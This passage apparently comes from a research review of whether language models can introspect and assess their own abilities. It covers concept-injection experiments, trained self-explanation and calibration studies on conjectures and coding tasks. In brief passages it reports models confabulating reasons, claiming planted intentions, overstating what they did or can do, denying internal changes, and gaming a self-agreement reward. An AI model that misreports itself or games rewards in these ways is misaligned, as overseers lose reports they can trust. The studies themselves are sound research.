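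The result depended heavily on telling the model what to look for. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, injections raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of 50 responses suggested awareness of the injected concept. The models' successful reports may also have included made-up details. Opus 4.1 described one injected thought as "overly intense", and the experiment could not confirm that description.

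A second experiment tested reports about intentions. Lindsey forced the model to reply to an unrelated sentence with the word "bread", then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model normally said the word was an accident. When Lindsey injected the bread direction into the activations from before the reply, the model more often said the word was intentional, and sometimes made up a reason for it. Injecting the direction after the reply did not have a similar effect. The model was therefore using earlier activations to judge whether the word was its own. But using those activations also led it to claim an intention that Lindsey had planted, and its explanations were as unreliable as those of Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers.

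### Injections and unusual prompts

In Lindsey's main experiment, a model could succeed at detection by noticing something unusual, without recognising that anyone had altered its activations. Singh and colleagues separated these possibilities by adding trials with an odd prompt and no injection. The prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept.

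In the first version, the models could report only an injection or no injection. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern, with few false alarms in ordinary trials, but they also often reported injections when the prompt was odd. The researchers then added a third option, that someone had manipulated the text. Llama performed close to chance and chose "injection" too often, while Qwen usually answered that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B largely reproduced Lindsey's result in the first version but also failed the second.

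The first result is not very damaging, because a model that noticed the manipulation had no suitable way to report it. The second is more damaging, because the sentence about the obsession was in the prompt and the models could have identified those trials just by reading it. Singh and colleagues note that even a model that passed would not have demonstrated second-order representation. They could not test the Claude models from the original experiment. A model might also observe its own state correctly without knowing what caused it.

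Singh and colleagues also examined a kind of experiment that Ji-An and colleagues introduced in 2025. Researchers record a model's activations on a set of sentences and sort the sentences into two groups based on those activations. They then show the model some sentences with their group labels and ask it to label new ones. Because the labels come from the model's activations, labeling the new sentences correctly might seem to show that the model can observe its activations.

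But a simple classifier matched or outperformed the model when given only the representations of the words before the model had processed them. The labels could therefore be predicted from the input, so success did not require privileged access. In another experiment of this type, the labels reflected whether a model relied more on its own knowledge or on a false statement in the prompt. For Gemma 3 27B, a classifier given only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", predicted one set of labels with 57% accuracy, compared with 48% for the model.

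When Singh and colleagues made the labels unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the models' accuracy fell almost to that of always choosing the more common label. This is weaker evidence against introspection, because an arbitrary pattern in the activations could be hard to learn from a few examples even for a model that could observe it.

### Models that detect an injection but misname it

Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model named the injected concept. But steering a model towards bread makes it more likely to write about bread whether or not it has observed anything. Lederman and Mahowald's *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) separated detecting that a concept had been injected from naming the concept. They tested two large open models with 821 concepts and excluded incoherent responses from the detection rates.

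| Model | Detection rate at the best layer | Correct naming at its best layer | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 |

"Apple" made up 74.8% of Qwen's wrong guesses and was also Llama's most common mistake. The models' wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words, whatever concept the researchers had injected. If the models had a vague impression of the injected concept, we would expect their wrong guesses to be related to it.

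The timing of Qwen's guesses also suggests that the steering pushed the text towards the concept. Wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into the response, while correct ones took between 15 and 43 words on average, depending on the layer, which would have given the steering time to take effect. When the researchers stopped steering at the end of the prompt, Qwen detected injections about as often but mentioned the right concept much less often, especially when they had injected it in later layers.

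Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something has happened and then guess what it was. They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account, in which people get a real signal that something is unusual but make up the explanation.

The detection rates overstate how well Qwen detects injections. At many layers, Qwen was just as likely to report that another model had received an injection, which it had no way of observing. Even at one of the better settings, it reported detecting a feeling of having hands in 29% of trials. At the layers the researchers examined most closely, it reported injections more often than it made these false claims, so some of the detection is real. But the false-alarm rate of zero in trials without steering makes the reports look more trustworthy than they are.

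### Mechanisms behind the reports

Later studies looked for the parts of a model that produce these reports. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Macar, Lindsey and colleagues studied Gemma 3 27B and found a group of late features, which they call gates, that favour the answer "No" when nothing is unusual. An injection activates many earlier features, each sensitive to changes in a particular direction. These features suppress the gates, which allows the model to answer "Yes".

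The researchers confirmed this by altering the gates. When they reset the gates to their values from a run without an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. The model could still name the concept fairly often if they made it begin with a statement that it had detected one. This supports Lederman and Mahowald's view that detection and naming are largely separate. When the researchers copied the gates' values from runs with an injection into runs without one, the model reported injections up to 25.1% of the time.

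These results answer the objection that some concepts merely push the model towards "yes". If a single direction controlled the answer, adding a direction and adding its opposite should not both lead to detection, but both did in 23.3% of the tested pairs of easily detected concepts. They don't answer Singh and colleagues' objection about second-order representation, because features that switch off a default "No" when activations are unusual could still be an alarm, though a more elaborate one than an alarm with one threshold.

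Training strongly influenced the reports. Gemma's base model, which had learned to predict text but not yet to act as an assistant, claimed to detect an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers published versions from several stages of training, began to distinguish trials with an injection from those without only after training on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Removing the direction that makes Gemma refuse requests raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% at a lower injection strength, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. A model may therefore have learned to deny noticing anything, so its denials are poor evidence about its internal states.

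Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, used a task that is easier to score. The prompt contained ten labelled words, and the researchers injected a concept at one of them or at none. The model had to answer with that word's label or "none". They read the answer from the probabilities of its first token, so the model couldn't use its own response as a clue.

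| Model | Correct position, with injection | Correct "none", without injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54.5% | 89.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.3% | 62.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66.0% | 87.8% |

Guessing a position at random would be right 10% of the time. The text was the same wherever the injection was, so an outside reader could not have done better than chance. This is good evidence of privileged access, though only for favourable cases, because the researchers kept the 300 concepts whose injections each model located best. Injecting random directions of the same size did not work, and neither did putting the concept words in the text without an injection.

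They also found that some attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, controlled whether the model reported an injection, while others controlled which position it named. When the researchers combined "whether" signals from an injection at one position with "where" signals from an injection at another, the model named the second position in 38% to 40% of trials and the first in 3% to 5%, which a general signal that something was wrong could not explain.

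Zou and colleagues argue that anomaly detection can be a form of introspection. Under Lindsey's criteria, they say, detecting an internal change counts as introspective access if the model's report depends on the change, comes from inside the model and does more than translate the change into words. This is a reasonable use of the term, but Singh and colleagues require more than detection. An attention head could find the altered token much as it finds an unusual word in a sentence, without the model representing that its own state has changed.

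Not every study finds even this limited ability. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, altered several kinds of internal components in eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters and asked the models whether anything had changed. When a random altered run was compared with a random unaltered one, the models' reports favoured the altered run 50.07% of the time, which is no better than guessing. Probes detected the changes in the activations of two models with 75.0% and 95.8% accuracy. A model trained to report such changes correctly classified all 100 altered and all 100 unaltered runs. The information was therefore available, but without training the models did not use it in their answers.

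One model, Qwen2.5-7B, always gave the same answer about whether anything had changed, but it was less confident after an intervention. Its confidence separated altered from unaltered runs 64.7% of the time. Zou and colleagues tested models that were no larger, so size alone can't explain the different results. The choice of interventions probably matters, since they selected the most effective layer, strength and concepts.

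### Training models to explain themselves

If models can learn to report changes, they may also be able to learn to explain their ordinary processing. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models on three tasks and took the correct answers from existing methods of studying a model from outside:

- **Describing features.** The model receives a feature's direction as if it were a word and describes what activates it. The correct descriptions come from an automated method that compares the feature's activity across many texts.
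- **Predicting the effect of changed activations.** The researchers might replace part of the processing of "Paris is the capital of" with activations from "Rome is the capital of". They make the change and record the output, which the model has to predict.
- **Predicting the effect of removed text.** The model predicts whether its answer to a question would change without a hint, and what the new answer would be. The researchers remove the hint to find out.

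The researchers report that models explained themselves better than other models explained them on all three tasks. The last task is close to predicting one's own behaviour. For feature descriptions, they trained several models to explain Llama 3.1 8B. In the table, the first score is a judge's rating, from 0 to 100, of descriptions of new features. The second measures how well descriptions of complete sets of activations predicted the actual activity, where 100 is a perfect correlation.

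| Model giving the explanation | New features | Complete activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B itself | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, after aligning its activations | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Description of the most similar known feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |

Llama 3.1 8B beat a much larger model, so general ability doesn't explain its success. Its close relative, Llama 3 8B, did just as well, so the advantage seems to come from having similar internal representations, which doesn't require being the same model. Much of the larger model's disadvantage on new features disappeared when the researchers first trained a translation between its activations and those of Llama 3.1 8B.

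These models were not observing themselves at work, either. For the first task, researchers selected a direction and gave it to the model to interpret. They also trained a copy of the model to do the explaining and left the original unchanged. The method could be useful for studying models, but a model that describes a supplied feature well may still be unable to report which features it has just used.

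Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, study something closer to a report about a reasoning operation. They trained Qwen3-32B to make choices for 100 fictional characters, each with hidden preferences, such as how much the noise and price of a washing machine mattered. The training data included the choices but not the preferences. The researchers then asked the model, in a separate conversation, how heavily it weighed each factor. They could compare its answers with the weights that best explained its choices.

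Early in training, the model's choices already had a correlation of 0.82 with the hidden preferences, but its reports had a correlation of only about 0.25 with its choices. Later, these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83. The model had learned to report how it combined information, although nobody had trained it to do so.

To find out whether the reports and choices had a common cause, the researchers measured which newly trained parts of the model mattered for each. Across 32 pairs of models, the overlap averaged 0.34 in models with accurate reports and 0.08 in models with inaccurate ones, on a scale where identical patterns score 1. When the researchers switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task, the accurate models needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts than the inaccurate models to recover the same share of performance on the other task.

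This is better evidence than accuracy alone that the reports drew on whatever produced the choices. But the two groups overlapped, so the measurement can't verify an individual model's report. The preferences were also simple weighted sums, and the model described how it tended to choose, not what it did in a particular case.

### Testing a claim to have reasoned at a higher level

After an abstraction prompt, a model may say that it "reasoned at a higher level". Concept injection experiments give little support to such a claim. Researchers told models what to look for and added a strong, artificial signal, but the models often missed or misnamed it. A reasoning operation is harder to observe than a single concept because it involves selecting and combining information across many layers and tokens. An outsider could also predict the claim from the wording of the prompt.

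The claim therefore needs its own ground truth, starting with a definition of "higher level" with testable consequences. For a sum, it could mean using the formula n(n + 1)/2 instead of adding term by term. Researchers could look for a direction that switches the model between these methods and confirm its effect with a misprinted list, as before. The list should be short enough for the model to add without written working, such as the numbers from 1 to 12. Researchers could then apply the direction to the correct list, for which both methods give 78, and ask the model which method it used.

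| Wording of the prompt | Method set by steering | Report based on the method | Report based on the wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Term by term | Term by term | Term by term |
| Plain | Formula | Formula | Term by term |
| Abstract | Term by term | Term by term | Formula |
| Abstract | Formula | Formula | Formula |

The second and third rows distinguish a report about the operation from one that repeats the prompt's words. Another model could guess the method from the same prompts and answers, but it should be right only half the time, because the answer is always 78 and the researchers would choose the method at random. If the tested model did reliably better, it would have information that isn't in the text.

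That information might still be about the concept of a formula rather than the calculation. To check, researchers could apply the same steering while the model merely copied out the list. If the model then claimed to have used the formula, it would be reporting what the researchers had injected, since it had only copied the list.

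## Models' forecasts of what they can solve

A model's claim that it can solve a problem is much easier to check than its claim that it used a formula. But a single attempt is weak evidence of whether a forecast was accurate, because a model that correctly gives itself a 70% chance will still fail three times in ten. Researchers therefore compare many forecasts with the results.

Calibration is how closely a model's stated probabilities match its success rate. A well-calibrated model solves about 70% of the problems to which it gives a 70% chance. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to problems the model will solve than to those it won't. A model that solves 30% of all problems and gives every one a 30% chance is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination.

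### One hundred open conjectures

For *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues asked OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra in August 2026 to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a field that uses calculus to study curved shapes. The list was limited to conjectures that the model estimated it had at least a 50% chance of resolving in one or two focused sessions, and the model gave a probability for each. Copies of the model then worked on all 100 for about three weeks, searching the literature, running computations and reviewing one another's work.

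The researchers excluded 13 problems. Eight already had solutions when the model gave its forecasts, including two the model had solved while compiling the list. The other five had faulty statements. In two of these, the model correctly answered the question as written, but only because the statement left out a condition. On the remaining 87 problems, the average forecast was 0.617, which implies about 54 solutions. The model found 9, with computer-checked proofs.

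| Forecast | Problems | Average forecast | Solved | Success rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 2 | 0.048 | 0.477 |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 1 | 0.053 | 0.568 |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 3 | 0.176 | 0.548 |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 3 | 0.375 | 0.450 |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.900 | 0 | 0.000 | 0.900 |

The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of problems in each band:

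(42 × 0.477 + 19 × 0.568 + 17 × 0.548 + 8 × 0.450 + 1 × 0.900) / 87 = 0.513

A perfectly calibrated model would have a calibration error of 0. This model's forecasts were too high in every band, so its calibration error equals, apart from rounding, the average forecast minus the overall success rate (0.617 − 0.103). If the forecasts had been too high in some bands and too low in others, the errors would have partly cancelled in that subtraction but not in the calibration error.

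The Brier score uses individual problems instead of bands. It is the average of (p − y)², where p is the forecast and y is 1 if the model solved the problem and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. A failure on a problem rated at 0.5 adds 0.25 to the total, and a failure on one rated at 0.8 adds 0.64. Someone who always says 0.5 scores 0.25 whatever the outcomes. The model scored 0.351. It never gave a forecast below 0.5, so each of its 78 failures added at least 0.25 to the total, and its nine successes were too few to bring the average down to 0.25.

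The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen solved problem had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen unsolved one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The model scored 0.714. Its forecasts averaged 0.70 for the problems it solved and 0.61 for the others.

AUROC depends only on the order of the forecasts, so it can be fairly good even when the Brier score is worse than a constant guess would get. Dividing every forecast by six would lower the average to 0.103, the actual success rate, and the Brier score to about 0.090, without changing the AUROC. But giving every problem the same forecast of 0.103 would score 0.093, so the ranking improves the Brier score only slightly once the general optimism is corrected. The ranking could still help someone decide which problems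 to try first, since the model solved 4 of the 17 problems it rated at 0.75 or higher (24%) and 5 of the other 70 (7%).

### How far the result can be trusted

The model chose the problems and kept only those it gave itself at least a 50% chance of solving, which favours overestimates. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving each problem and its forecasts vary at random between 10% and 50%. Its forecasts are right on average, but the highest ones are much too optimistic. We therefore can't tell from the study whether the model overestimates its chances on problems in general.

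It does show that forecasts of 50% or more were far too high. A well-calibrated model would solve at least half of the problems it rated at 50% or more, even if the problems were selected by their forecasts. But the instruction to find 100 qualifying problems may have raised the forecasts. Nearly half of the 87 were in the lowest band, as we would expect if the model had trouble finding enough problems that qualified.

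The forecasts assumed one or two sessions of work, and three weeks was probably more than that, which makes the low success rate more striking. But Khaitan and colleagues do not report how much effort went into each problem. If the model worked harder on the problems it had rated highly, that extra effort could have made its forecasts more accurate.

Five of the nine solutions came from two groups of linked conjectures, in which one idea led to two or three solutions. When the researchers resampled the data with related problems kept together, the 95% interval for AUROC ran from 0.407 to 0.906, which includes 0.5, the value expected from guessing. In the better-known half of the list, the model solved only one problem, and it had given that problem the lowest forecast allowed. The results are therefore strong evidence that the model was overconfident, but only weak evidence that it could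 tell which problems it was more likely to solve.

Khaitan and colleagues report that the model repeatedly mistook a plausible reduction for a proof. For example, it estimated an 85% chance that it would prove a conjecture about a surface called the critical hyperbolic catenoid. It reduced the conjecture to two conditions on the signs of certain quantities, but did not prove those conditions.

### Forecasts on programming tasks

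Models are also overconfident on ordinary tasks that they haven't chosen. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) gave Llama, GPT and Claude models 1,140 short Python tasks. They asked each model for its chance of success on each task and separately had it attempt the task. They switched off reasoning so that a model couldn't solve the task in its trace before giving its forecast.

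Every model overestimated its success rate, even though the prompt warned that a failure could be very costly. Most models were better than chance at distinguishing tasks they would solve from tasks they would fail. More capable Claude models were less overconfident and seemed better at making this distinction, but most Claude models were still worse at it than several Llama and GPT models. The Llama and GPT families did not improve with general ability.

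Newer models also overestimate their success. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked three models to forecast their success on two sets of command-line tasks before they took any action. GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points on one set and 15 on the other. The gaps were 22 and 24 points for Tmax-9B and 38 and 41 points for Qwen3.5-9B, both small models. All three models lowered their forecasts for the harder set, but not by enough.

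Barkan and colleagues also tested whether models learn from failures that cost them money. They offered each model nine programming contracts in a row. A correct solution earned $1, an incorrect one cost $1, and the model had a 50% chance of being able to solve each task. Accepting every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, while accepting only those the model could solve would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered.

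GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many contracts, and its profit stayed close to zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half of them by the fifth contract, and its profit rose. Its discrimination did not improve and its average forecast fell only a little, but it profited by becoming more selective, which works as long as the forecasts contain some information about success. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also learned to earn more, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model. All the models continued to forecast success more than half the time. The prompt told them that a failed contract meant they had been overconfident and should be more careful, so the models that earned more may have been following this advice more than drawing their own conclusions.

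In a third experiment, five OpenAI and five Claude models tried to fix problems in real software, with up to 70 actions per task, and gave a new forecast after each action. The Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so. The Sonnet models quickly gained confidence on tasks they went on to complete, which at first improved their discrimination. They then slowly gained confidence on the tasks they would fail, and their discrimination fell below its starting level. Most OpenAI models discriminated better over the course of a task. Reasoning models did no better than the others.

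Forecasts made during a task are harder to score than those made beforehand. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) argues that these forecasts should predict whether the whole task will succeed, because several next steps may be equally good. It also warns that pooling forecasts from all steps mixes foresight with differences in difficulty and progress. Barkan and colleagues scored each step separately, which removes the effect of progress but not of difficulty.

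### Asking about effort and ability

Asking for a probability may not be the best way to find out what a model can do. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models answer questions from 38 tasks and then rate themselves from 1 to 10 on seven scales. These included confidence, effort, understanding of the task and ability to do it, as well as scales concerning feelings, such as pleasantness.

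Effort and ability often predicted failure as well as confidence did, or better. On the harder tasks, each model's best scale had an AUROC about 7 percentage points higher than confidence for commercial models and 9 points higher for open ones. These figures overstate the advantage over confidence, because the researchers picked the best of seven scales, including confidence, after seeing the results. But effort was the best scale too often for luck to be a likely explanation, and adding it to confidence improved predictions for every model. The scales about feelings added very little.

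Effort ratings predicted failure best on tasks that required reasoning, while ability and confidence ratings predicted it better on tasks that mostly required recalling facts, probably because a model can recall a wrong fact as easily as a right one. Effort ratings still predicted failure after the researchers controlled for the length of the answer, so they don't simply reflect length.

In another experiment, six of the models could decline to answer difficult questions. The table shows how often they were right when they answered.

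| Model | Must answer | May decline | Considers confidence first | Considers effort first | Considers confidence, effort and ability first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 mini | 38.5% | 44.8% | 45.6% | 45.7% | 45.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 28.2% | 32.2% | 35.2% | 39.4% | 41.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 38.2% | 44.4% | 45.7% | 46.9% | 53.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52.4% | 52.5% | 52.8% | 53.0% | 53.2% |
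| Qwen3 30B | 27.7% | 29.0% | 29.0% | 29.4% | 29.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.6% | 27.4% | 27.8% | 27.0% | 29.3% |

Claude and DeepSeek benefited most from considering all three. But a model can raise this percentage by declining more often, as long as it has some idea of which questions are hard. Bhattacharyya and colleagues also report an F1 score, which combines the share of declined questions that the model would have got wrong with the share of would-be wrong answers that it avoided by declining. Considering effort raised Claude's F1 from 0.323 to 0.594, but declining every question would have given it 0.84, because Claude got most of them wrong. Comparing the prompts at equal rates of declining would show whether they improved Claude's judgement or only made it more cautious.

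### Models that underrate themselves

None of these studies found a model whose stated probabilities were too low on average. The closest evidence comes from the effort ratings, which Bhattacharyya and colleagues converted into estimates of success. Several of these estimates were below the model's actual accuracy, but this result depends on the conversion, because a rating of effort is not a forecast.

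Individual underestimates are easier to find. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) describes a case in which DeepSeek-V3.1 was asked how to make yourself sneeze. It gave the right answer, to look into sunlight, and its answers were consistent across repeated attempts. But it wrote that it was "not completely confident", which led to a low confidence score.

Averages can hide many such cases. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, trained models to decide before each problem whether to solve it themselves or pass it to a stronger model. One version of Qwen3-4B chose to solve 82.4% of a set of mathematics problems and was able to solve 81.8%. Although these rates nearly match, only 79.0% of its decisions were right. These figures imply that it kept about 11% of all the problems although it couldn't solve them, and passed on about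 10% that it could have solved.

### Information a model has but does not report

A model's internal activity can contain better information about whether it will solve a problem than its forecasts do. Agolli (2026), in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, distinguishes between information a system contains, information it uses to decide which conclusions to keep, and information available when it assesses itself.

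Classifiers that read a model's activations can test whether those activations contain information about whether its answers are right. *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?* (Ghasemabadi and Niu, 2025) describes Gnosis, a classifier with about 5 million parameters that examines a model's last-layer activations and attention patterns over a whole answer. Ghasemabadi and Niu trained it on answers automatically marked right or wrong, without changing the model itself. On competition mathematics, Gnosis reached an AUROC of 0.95 for Qwen3 1.7B, compared with 0.86 for a simple probe that saw only the end of the answer. For the same model, Gnosis reached 0.87 on trivia and 0.80 on academic questions. It was nearly as accurate after seeing 40% of an answer, so it could be used to stop a failing attempt early.

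Gnosis needs at least part of an answer, so it does not show what a model could have predicted before answering. Ghasemabadi and Niu also didn't compare it with the models' own stated confidence. Agolli cites a more direct comparison by Orgad and colleagues. In one of their results, for a single model and set of questions, a classifier that read the model's activations reached an AUROC of 0.85, while asking the model whether its answer was true reached 0.74. The activations therefore contained information about correctness that the model's reports left out, though the classifier had the advantage of training on marked answers.

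Stated confidence also depends on factors unrelated to the answer's chance of being right. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) asked models to rate their confidence in each of the four options in multiple-choice questions. The four ratings should total 100%, but they totaled between 135% and 243% when the answer appeared to come from a user, and between 198% and 315% when it appeared to come from the model itself.

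### Whether confidence guides decisions

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) found that models use some form of confidence. Four models, including GPT-4o and Gemma 3 27B, answered 1,000 factual multiple-choice questions. The researchers measured confidence as the probability each model gave its chosen option, then asked the questions again and let the models decline. Models were more likely to decline questions they had answered with low confidence the first time, and this effect was about ten times as large as those of alternative explanations. The researchers left out Llama 3.1 70B because it declined only 4% of the questions, so the result applies only to models that decline reasonably often.

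The researchers also steered Gemma's activations along a "confidence" direction, which made it decline to answer less often, and along the opposite direction, which made it decline more often. This is weaker evidence than it seems that the direction represents confidence. They calculated it from the difference in activations between questions on which Gemma strongly preferred answering to declining and questions on which it only slightly preferred answering. The direction might therefore represent only a reluctance to decline, and adding it would still reduce declining.

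Stated confidence also helped to predict which questions the models would decline, but it predicted which answers were right less well than the answer probabilities did. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, a 2026 study with a similar design, reaches the conclusion stated in its title. A stated confidence of 90% may reflect a model's readiness to answer more than its chance of being right.

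*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models become more cautious when the penalty for mistakes is larger. A right answer earned 1 point, declining earned 0, and a wrong answer lost between 0.1 and 100 points. If c is the probability of being right and λ is the penalty, answering earns c − (1 − c)λ points on average, which is positive only if c is greater than λ/(1 + λ). With a penalty of 10, a model should therefore answer only if it is at least 91% confident.

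The ten models hardly changed their behaviour and answered almost everything even at the highest penalties. Telling them to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference. The table shows results for four of the models on Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult set of questions, averaged over penalties of 10 or more. The scores account for the size of the penalty.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Decisions that fit the stated confidence | Actual score | Score if it had followed its confidence |
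|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 40% | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| GPT-5 mini | 67% | 26% | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 with reasoning | 76% | 12% | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| Qwen3-Next with reasoning | 94% | 49% | −0.790 | −0.369 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the models know how uncertain they are but don't act on it. The last column supports only part of this. If the models had used their own confidence to decide when to answer, all ten would have scored much higher, but each would still have scored below 0, which is the score for declining every question. So the models answered too often given their confidence, and their confidence was also much too high.

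These results and those of Barkan and colleagues, who found that models' decisions about contracts were roughly rational given their forecasts, can both be true because the two studies tested different things. Barkan and colleagues tested whether each model had a consistent cut-off, accepting contracts above some probability and declining those below it. They estimated the cut-off from the model's own choices, and the stakes were always $1. Wang and colleagues' test requires the cut-off to rise with the penalty. A model that answers whenever it is more than 60% confident would pass the first test but fail the second. In the contract experiment, the models also gave the forecast and the decision in the same line, so they could easily make the two agree.

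In another part of Kumaran and colleagues' study, models told to decline to answer below a stated level of confidence did use their confidence to decide. Models may therefore be able to apply a cut-off they are given but fail to work one out from the penalties. A program outside the model could apply the formula instead, but its decisions would be only as good as the model's forecasts.

### Training models to assess themselves

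Since prompting alone didn't produce reliable assessments, Yang and colleagues tried training. They first had each model attempt every problem five times. For mathematics, they counted a problem as solvable if at least one attempt was right. They then trained the model to predict, before answering, whether it could solve a problem.

This training also changes the ability that the model is supposed to assess. For example, a model might be trained to say that it can solve a certain equation, but the training might make it so much worse at mathematics that it no longer can. Its assessment would then match the original label but be wrong. Yang and colleagues therefore repeated the five attempts after training and compared the model's decisions with its new abilities.

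They compared several training methods. In label-only training, the model learned to give only the correct decision. In a second method, it trained on explanations it had generated itself and learned to write one before giving its decision. In a third, it learned by trial and error, with a reward whenever its decision matched the label. The table shows the results for mathematics. The first number in each cell is the F1 score averaged over the two possible decisions (1 is perfect), and the second is the share of its original solving ability that the model kept.

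| Model | Before training | Labels only | Own explanations | Trial and error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.53 | 0.40 (10.5%) | 0.68 (91.9%) | 0.80 (98.8%) |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.51 | 0.41 (13.3%) | 0.65 (95.0%) | 0.80 (100.7%) |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.49 | 0.76 (89.2%) | 0.66 (98.8%) | 0.77 (101.4%) |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.51 | 0.73 (84.3%) | 0.67 (98.2%) | 0.75 (100.9%) |
| OLMo2-7B | 0.74 | 0.30 (2.1%) | 0.84 (96.6%) | 0.89 (101.9%) |
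| OLMo2-13B | 0.67 | 0.28 (3.0%) | 0.78 (49.7%) | 0.89 (100.8%) |

Label-only training nearly destroyed the solving ability of four of the six models. In one case the researchers followed more closely, the model fitted the original labels better and better as its ability declined, so checking it only against those labels would have suggested that the training was working.

Training by trial and error preserved the models' ability on individual problems as well as on average. Across eight tests in mathematics and programming, 4.5% of problems changed between solvable and unsolvable, slightly fewer than the 5.4% the researchers would expect from chance differences between attempts. The researchers also tried other kinds of training designed to protect the model's ability. These kept nearly all of it in several cases but produced worse assessments, so the advantage of trial and error doesn't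 come only from preserving ability.

A model could score fairly well just by learning that one source of problems is easier than another. But shuffling each model's decisions among problems from the same source lowered the scores by 3 to 10 percentage points, so the models had also learned something about individual problems. The skill carried over to a new subject too, as training on mathematics raised Qwen3-1.7B's F1 score for assessing its programming from 0.36 to 0.64.

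However, the definition of "solvable" is generous, since a mathematics problem counts if the model solves it at least once in five attempts. A model with only a 13% chance of success per attempt will do that about half the time, so its decision to keep a problem doesn't mean that its first answer will probably be right. The decisions were still useful when each model had to choose between answering and calling a much larger one. Qwen3-4B and the larger model together got 80% of mathematics problems right, compared with 72% when the same number of calls went to randomly chosen problems.

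*KnowRL* (Kale and Dhami, 2025) tried to train self-assessment without checking any answers. A model invents tasks that it considers feasible or infeasible for itself. It then judges each task eight times, and the reward is the share of judgements that agree with the majority. After 25 rounds of training, Llama 3.1 8B's judgements matched its own classification of the tasks 43.1% of the time, up from 33.6%. The reported 28% gain is relative, and the absolute gain is 9.6 percentage points.

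Rewarding agreement is risky because a model that calls every task feasible always agrees with itself. Kale and Dhami noticed a milder version of this problem, in which the models learned to produce very simple or very complicated tasks, and certain phrases, that made agreement easy. The researchers filtered out repetitive tasks, unnatural wording and words such as "video", which make a task easy for text-only models to classify as infeasible.

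Llama's F1 score on an outside test rose from 56.1% to 63.1%, which makes it less likely that the model had only become more consistent. But the test measures whether models can tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones. A model could learn to recognise questions that nobody can answer and still be unable to predict which of the others it would get wrong.

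## Whether a model's account of its limits is about itself

The model that forecast its success on open conjectures gave somewhat higher probabilities to the ones it later solved. Its forecasts may have drawn on information about its own abilities, or only about which conjectures are hard for any AI system. Measures such as AUROC can't distinguish between these explanations, as an invented example shows. Two models, A and B, each attempt the same 100 problems, and someone forecasts the results without knowing which model is which.

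| Who solves the problem | Number of problems | Forecast for either model |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 50 | 90% |
| Only A | 10 | 50% |
| Only B | 10 | 50% |
| Neither | 30 | 10% |

These forecasts have an AUROC of 0.98 for both A and B, although they use no information specific to either model. Such information could only improve the forecasts on the 20 problems that one model solves and the other doesn't, and on those the AUROC is 0.5, which is chance. If A made the same forecasts about itself, it would seem to know its limits very well, but this would not be evidence of privileged access, because an outsider could make them too.

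### Changing only the subject of the question

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) made this comparison on nine evaluations. One measured knowledge, and the others measured behaviour such as demographic bias, lying under pressure, breaking a company's rules and giving up a correct answer when a user objects. The paper tested six small and medium-sized models, and it tested Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both with and without reasoning, for a total of twelve model entries.

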